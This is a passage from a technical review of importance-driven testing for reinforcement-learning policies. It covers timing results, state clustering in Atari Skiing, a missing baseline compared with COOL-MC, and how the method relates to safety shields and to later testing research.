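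The first policy takes wrong turns at several crossings and then fails to arrive within 100 steps. IMT established this in 24.70 seconds and MT in 36.79. The second policy is optimal from every state, and both methods took about 9.84 seconds to prove it. The ranking therefore saved about a third of the time on the first policy and none on the second, although the city and settings were the same. Pranger and colleagues say that both methods only had to query the policy at crossings. That would explain a small difference, since IMT gains most when MT spends queries on states where the choice of action doesn't matter.

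RT found failures from 13.25 states on average with a budget of 2,000 queries and up to 100 steps per run. If a run fails only when the agent hasn't arrived after 100 steps, each failure uses 100 queries, and the budget allows at most 20 failures. So RT's count is low partly because of its budget. The same budget was enough to query all 426 states more than four times.

### Clustering and Atari Skiing

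For models with millions of states, Pranger and colleagues add a variant that tests only some of the important states and assumes that similar ones behave alike. Each round starts with the usual estimates and ranking. The tester then groups all states ranked above a cut-off by their features and rank. It can use any clustering algorithm, and the experiment used k-means, which places points into $k$ groups around central values.

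The tester then picks a fixed share of the states in each cluster at random and runs the policy from them for a number of steps. If any run violates the objective, all the states in the cluster count as unsafe; otherwise, they all count as safe. The algorithm makes these states end points of the model, labelled safe or unsafe, and in the next round it recalculates the estimates for the states that lead to them.

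The test environment was Atari Skiing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Skiing* page, the player must pass through all the gates as fast as possible and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed. A skier who hits a gate or a tree jumps back up and continues. The safety objective is stricter and allows no collision with a tree or pole within 200 steps. Pranger and colleagues used an existing policy, *atari_2B_atari_skiing_1111*, which edbeeching (2022) had uploaded to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

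Pranger et al. clustered states with a rank above 0.8 and tested 20% of the states in each cluster, using average cluster sizes of 25, 50, 100 and 150. The policy avoided obstacles well unless it started too close to one. Clusters averaging 25 states worked best, reducing the number of tests by up to a factor of five compared with testing states individually. Larger clusters saved fewer tests because one failure in a large cluster marks many harmless states as unsafe, and the next rounds then have to test around them.

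Testing one state in five should give about a fivefold saving. The saving doesn't show that the clusters are good, because skipping four out of five states at random would save as much. The quality of the clusters depends on how often the untested states behave differently from the tested ones. The paper reports how many states received each verdict, but not how many verdicts were wrong. Pranger and colleagues could have estimated this from their own data, since they also tested the same policy without clustering.

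A "safe" verdict for a cluster is a statistical judgement, because the tester runs the policy from only a sample of the cluster's states. In a cluster of 25 states, it samples five. If the policy is unsafe in one of the 25, the tester has an 80% chance of missing it. If it is unsafe in three, the chance of missing all three is about 50%. Verdicts on larger clusters are more reliable for the same share of unsafe states. With 12 unsafe states in a cluster of 100, the tester samples 20 states and has about a 6% chance of missing all 12.

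Mistakes can also spread to other states. Wrongly marking a state safe raises the pessimistic estimate of every state that leads to it, so the algorithm may mistakenly treat those states as proven safe too. Optimistic estimates fall in the same way when a state is wrongly marked unsafe. After clustering, neither estimate is a guaranteed bound on the policy's true safety.

Clustering shortened the whole evaluation by about a third, from 127 minutes to 86. Testing time fell by about three quarters, from 35.9 minutes to 8.5, while the time for the estimates fell from 59 minutes to 40. Pranger and colleagues did not report results for MT in this environment, so their largest test provides no evidence about what the ranking itself adds.

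### The missing baseline

The simplest alternative to selecting which states to test is to query the policy once in every state, delete the actions it doesn't choose and check the Markov chain that remains. This would give the exact probability of safety for every state after one round of model checking. In the drone experiment it would take 25,517 queries, about half as many as RT used, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

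The paper's timings suggest that IMT would have been slower than querying every state at once. If MT queried nearly all the drone's states, as it did in the grid, it ran about 51 rounds of 500 queries, averaging about 35 seconds each at the lowest noise level and 79 seconds at the highest. Querying every state at once would need one such round, while IMT took 269 and 2,422 seconds in total. A neural network would take longer per query than the drone's precomputed policy. At the grid network's rate of about 3 milliseconds per query, this would add about 85 seconds for the whole drone model. These estimates are rough because the paper doesn't report how long individual rounds took, but the margin is large.

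The tool COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) worked in much this way two years before Pranger and colleagues published their method. It starts from an initial state, queries the policy for its action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this until it has queried the policy in every reachable state, then passes the chain to the model checker Storm. Pranger and colleagues do not cite COOL-MC, and write that to their knowledge they are the first to use such model-based formal techniques to analyse a trained policy.

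The tool has handled models much larger than the drone's. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Gross and colleagues checked a policy for avoiding moving obstacles on a chain of about 1.8 million states. Building the chain took 65 minutes and checking it took five. Checking failed on the next larger chain, which had about 3 million states. Gross (2026) also used *COOL-MC* to check a neural network that plans the maintenance of three bridges. The chain had 27,856 states, slightly more than the drone model, and the whole analysis took 51 seconds.

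Fixing all the actions first also saves memory. In one obstacle problem, the full MDP had about 119 million transitions and Storm ran out of memory. The chain for the trained policy had 29 million, and Storm could check it. For the bridges, the full MDP had 51 million transitions and the chain had 227,468. IMT has to start from the full MDP because it makes its estimates by comparing all the actions the policy might take. It can therefore run out of memory on a model that would be small enough to check if the tester queried the policy first.

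COOL-MC covers only the states the policy can reach from a given start. A tester who wants a verdict for every state has to query the policy in all of them, which may make the chain larger. This makes little difference for a model the size of the drone's.

The best argument for IMT is that some tests are much slower or riskier than querying a network for one action. On a physical robot, each test might take minutes and risk damage, so an hour of model checking could be worthwhile if it avoids a few hundred tests. Skiing comes closest to this case in the paper. Without clustering, its test runs took 28% of the total time, while the queries in the drone experiment took less than 0.01%. But most of the reported saving in Skiing comes from clustering, which gives up the proof. The experiments do not include a case where tests are slow and the version with guarantees takes less total time than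 testing every state.

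## How the method relates to shielding

A tester who has a model of the environment could also use it to build a shield, a program that runs alongside an agent and blocks actions that are too risky. Könighofer and Pranger also work on shields, and importance-driven testing uses the calculations behind them to test policies instead.

### How a shield works

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues distinguish two shield designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision to the agent, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shielding works with any algorithm, although a careless design can slow learning. For example, if the shield replaces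 "forward" with "turn left", the training program has to credit the reward to "turn left", or the agent will learn as if "forward" had earned it.

Both designs need a definition of "too risky". The risk of an action is the probability of violating safety within a set number of steps if the agent takes it now and the safest available actions afterwards. The designer chooses a threshold $\lambda$, the highest acceptable risk, and the shield allows every action whose risk is at most $\lambda$. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least risky action.

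The choice of threshold affects how well the agent performs its task. In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. With a threshold of $\lambda = 0$, the drone learned to fly around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it could fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and got a higher reward than with no shield.

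### The same numbers, used differently

A shield's risk and the optimistic estimate describe the same future. Both assume the safest possible decisions after the action, but one gives the probability of a violation and the other the probability of staying safe:

$$risk(s, a, n) = 1 - e_{opt}(s, a, n).$$

A shield compares each of these risks with $\lambda$. IMT ranks the state by how far apart they are:

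$$rank(s, n) = \max_{a \in A} risk(s, a, n) - \min_{a \in A} risk(s, a, n).$$

Anyone who has computed a shield for the same model and number of steps can therefore get the first importance ranking by subtraction. The methods differ after the first round of queries, when IMT recalculates its estimates using the policy's own actions, while the shield's risks never depend on the policy.

The same tool, TEMPEST, does both calculations. TEMPEST, which Pranger mainly develops, adds shield construction to the model checker Storm, and Pranger and colleagues used it for the estimates and the ranking. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call it the only tool they know of that builds shields for probabilistic environments. Their new Python library, TempestPy, calculates all the risks once before training and stores them. By default, it also selects sound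 calculation methods, which avoid the errors that can occur when value iteration stops too early.

### Critical states and highly ranked states

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which Pranger and Könighofer co-authored, sorts states by these risks so that people can understand why a shield intervenes. A state is unsafe if it already violates the safety property, dangerous if every action's risk exceeds the threshold, critical if only some actions' risks do, and safe if none do.

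The agent's choice matters in both critical states and highly ranked ones, but the two sets differ, as the following examples with two actions and $\lambda = 0.05$ show.

| Risks of the two actions | Category | Importance rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.03 | Safe | 0.02 |
| 0.04 and 0.06 | Critical | 0.02 |
| 0 and 0.80 | Critical | 0.80 |
| 0.20 and 0.90 | Dangerous | 0.70 |

A state whose rank is greater than $\lambda$ must be critical or dangerous, because risks between 0 and $\lambda$ can't differ by more than $\lambda$. But a critical state can rank very low if its risks lie just above and just below $\lambda$, and a dangerous state can rank very high.

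Ranking dangerous states high can be useful because the policy's choice in them can decide the verdict on other states. This is true even of the state in the last row, which IMT marks as failing before it makes any query because even the best policy has a 20% risk there. Suppose a step from a neighbouring state leads to this dangerous state with probability 0.1 and to safety otherwise. The neighbour's total risk is then 0.02 if the policy makes the better choice in the dangerous state and 0.09 if it makes the worse one, so the neighbour is within the threshold of 0.05 only if the policy makes the better choice.

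### Small risks that add up

A shield that judges one action at a time can miss risk that adds up over several steps, as an example from the review shows. An agent passes through four states, $S_0$ to $S_3$, and chooses A or B in each. A always leads safely to the next state, while B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over the four steps, so the agent may choose B only once.

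In $S_0$, the shield calculates a risk of 0.1 for B, because the agent could choose A from then on. This is within the limit, so the shield allows B. If the agent survives, the same is true in each of the next three states. An agent that always chooses B therefore never triggers the shield, yet it reaches a bad state with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. In the terms used by Rieder and colleagues, all four states are safe.

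IMT would expose this policy. At first all four states have a rank of 0.1, and the optimistic estimate for $S_0$ is 1. If the tester queries one state per round, the first answer lowers this estimate to 0.9, which still meets the specification. The second answer lowers it to 0.81, which proves that the policy fails from $S_0$. After four queries, both estimates are about 0.66, which corresponds to the full 34% risk.

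Könighofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives to this kind of shield. One keeps track of past risks and allows B only once. Such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too strict, because they count risks the agent has already survived. The other forbids B altogether. That works in this example, but in other models it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

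Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always guarantee a limit on risk while allowing every policy that meets it. In their example, an agent enters a left or right room with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is. To allow both such policies, the shield has to allow the fatal action in each room, but then it also allows a policy that chooses the fatal action in both rooms and always fails. The shield can't distinguish these policies because the agent visits only one room per run.

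IMT can distinguish them by querying the policy in both rooms, which is an advantage of testing a fixed policy over supervising an unknown one. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep the total risk within the limit, but these shields have to block some acceptable policies. One of them, the pessimistic shield, assumes the worst about every path the agent didn't take, much as IMT's pessimistic estimate does about untested states. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no added risk.

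A shield can also fail by looking too few steps ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. The trained policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, and in 0% when it looked ahead 100 steps. Pranger and colleagues avoided this problem in the lava grid and drone experiments by setting no step limit.

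### Why test if a shield is possible?

A shield can protect any agent, even an untrained one, and it prevents violations instead of reporting them. But it has to run for as long as the agent does. At every step it needs the agent's current state in the model, so someone has to write a program that translates the agent's observations into model states. The table of permitted actions can also be large. In Rieder and colleagues' shield for a simulated three-lane highway, it has 232,216 entries. IMT runs only before deployment and doesn't change the agent, but its results apply to only one policy, so a retrained agent has to be tested again.

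IMT needs the same kind of model as a shield, so its user could usually build a shield instead. It is hard to justify choosing IMT over a shield for the lava grid, where the threshold allows no risk and so small risks can't add up. After one round of model checking and no queries to the policy, a shield could keep any policy out of the lava wherever that is possible. IMT took five rounds to find where one policy fails, and someone would still have to repair that policy.

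Testing is more useful when the objective allows some risk, because IMT measures the total risk that a shield may let through. Testing also suits an outside evaluator who may query a policy but has no authority to alter the system. A safety shield doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task. If the shield blocks the only route a policy has learned, the agent may never reach its goal, and the performance version of IMT can detect this.

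A successful test can also show that a shield is unnecessary. Suppose IMT proves that a policy meets its objective, with threshold $\delta$, from every state. Then each action the policy takes has a risk of at most $1 - \delta$ if the policy also makes the later choices. The safest later choices can only lower this risk, so a shield with $\lambda = 1 - \delta$ would never intervene. However, a policy can fail its objective even if a shield never intervenes, as the agent that always chooses B shows.

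The two methods can also be combined. A deterministic policy with a fixed post-shield is still deterministic, so IMT can test them together. In the four-step example, it would report a 34% risk with the shield in place. Pranger and colleagues didn't test a shielded policy or compare IMT with a shield, so these arguments for choosing between the two are not backed by measurements.

In *Stefan Pranger*, an undated profile on the website of ISEC, his institute in Graz, Pranger writes that he builds lightweight monitors and shields instead of using "expensive offline verification methods or incomplete testing strategies". "Incomplete testing" describes fuzzing better than IMT, which covers every state of the model if it runs to the end without clustering. But IMT is then a form of offline verification, and its repeated model checking can make it expensive.

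### The model behind both guarantees

A shield depends on its model as much as an IMT proof does. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the agent away from it. A shield also can't ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

Shield designers can make the model smaller by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Testers can't simply do the same, because the policy's action may depend on the destination. If the model omits it, one model state stands for several situations in which the policy acts differently, so querying the policy once no longer justifies deleting the other actions. Pranger and colleagues plan to add abstraction techniques to IMT, and these will have to deal with this problem.

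If the probabilities are unknown, a designer can build a shield that treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. Such shields, which the review describes, need only a list of the possible outcomes. They are very cautious because they treat an extremely rare gust of wind the same as a common one.

Another approach is to generate the model from the code that defines the environment. Pranger and Könighofer do this for MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries, so the model matches the environment by construction. This removes much of the work of building models for toy worlds, but a real road or building has no such code. Even with a generated model, TEMPEST stores every state individually when it builds a shield, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts shielding to small state spaces.

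Researchers have also tried to learn the model from data. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and four co-authors let an agent explore an unknown grid and recorded its runs. They used an algorithm to merge parts of the recordings that had similar futures into the states of an MDP. They then built a shield from this MDP, let the agent explore further with it, and repeated the process. The first shield had to allow every action because there was no data yet, so it couldn't prevent early accidents.

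Brorholt and colleagues start with more knowledge, assuming that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, their program counts the outcomes and calculates a range for each probability. Suppose the range for an action's risk is 10% to 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

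In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. But caution did not always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect route it had explored well, because the shield rated unexplored alternatives as riskier.

One of their methods uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. To estimate a single probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 18,400 observations of the same action in the same state. In some of the experiments, the ranges never became narrow enough to be useful.

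IMT could use such ranges too. Its pessimistic estimate would then assume the worst probabilities within the ranges as well as the worst decisions in untested states. The guarantee would hold with a stated confidence instead of certainty, but it would also cover errors in the estimated probabilities. The drone model already came with ranges of this kind. Pranger and colleagues propose learning the MDP during the policy's training as future work. But training produces little data about states the agent rarely visits, and a tester may care most about those.

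### Later research on testing

Later papers have made little use of IMT. The review by Könighofer and colleagues doesn't cite it, and neither does the 2026 paper by Pranger and Könighofer, although the two also co-wrote the review and the IMT paper. The 2026 paper does cite COOL-MC as a tool for verifying policies.

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) appears to cite IMT alongside COOL-MC as an approach that samples the policy to make verification tractable. Its own method collects difficult tests that can be reused on many policies, with candidates drawn from a genetic algorithm and MDPFuzz. A failed test reveals a flaw only if some policy could have passed it, and without a model, Betten and colleagues could confirm this only by finding a policy that did. In Space Invaders, they found one for only 38% of the tests they had selected from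 the failures MDPFuzz found for a single policy. IMT's first optimistic estimate would give the best achievable probability of passing for every state before any policy queries, but it requires a model of the game.

Lin's method doesn't need a model because it relies on human judgement about which tasks are hard. For a simulated moon lander, it tests high initial speeds first, then spreads further tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. Lin compares it with fuzzing, search-based and generative methods. Difficulty differs from importance, because a lander that will crash whatever it does faces the hardest possible task but has an importance rank of 0. Still, a tester can usually say what makes a landing hard, and doing so takes far less work than writing down every state and probability.
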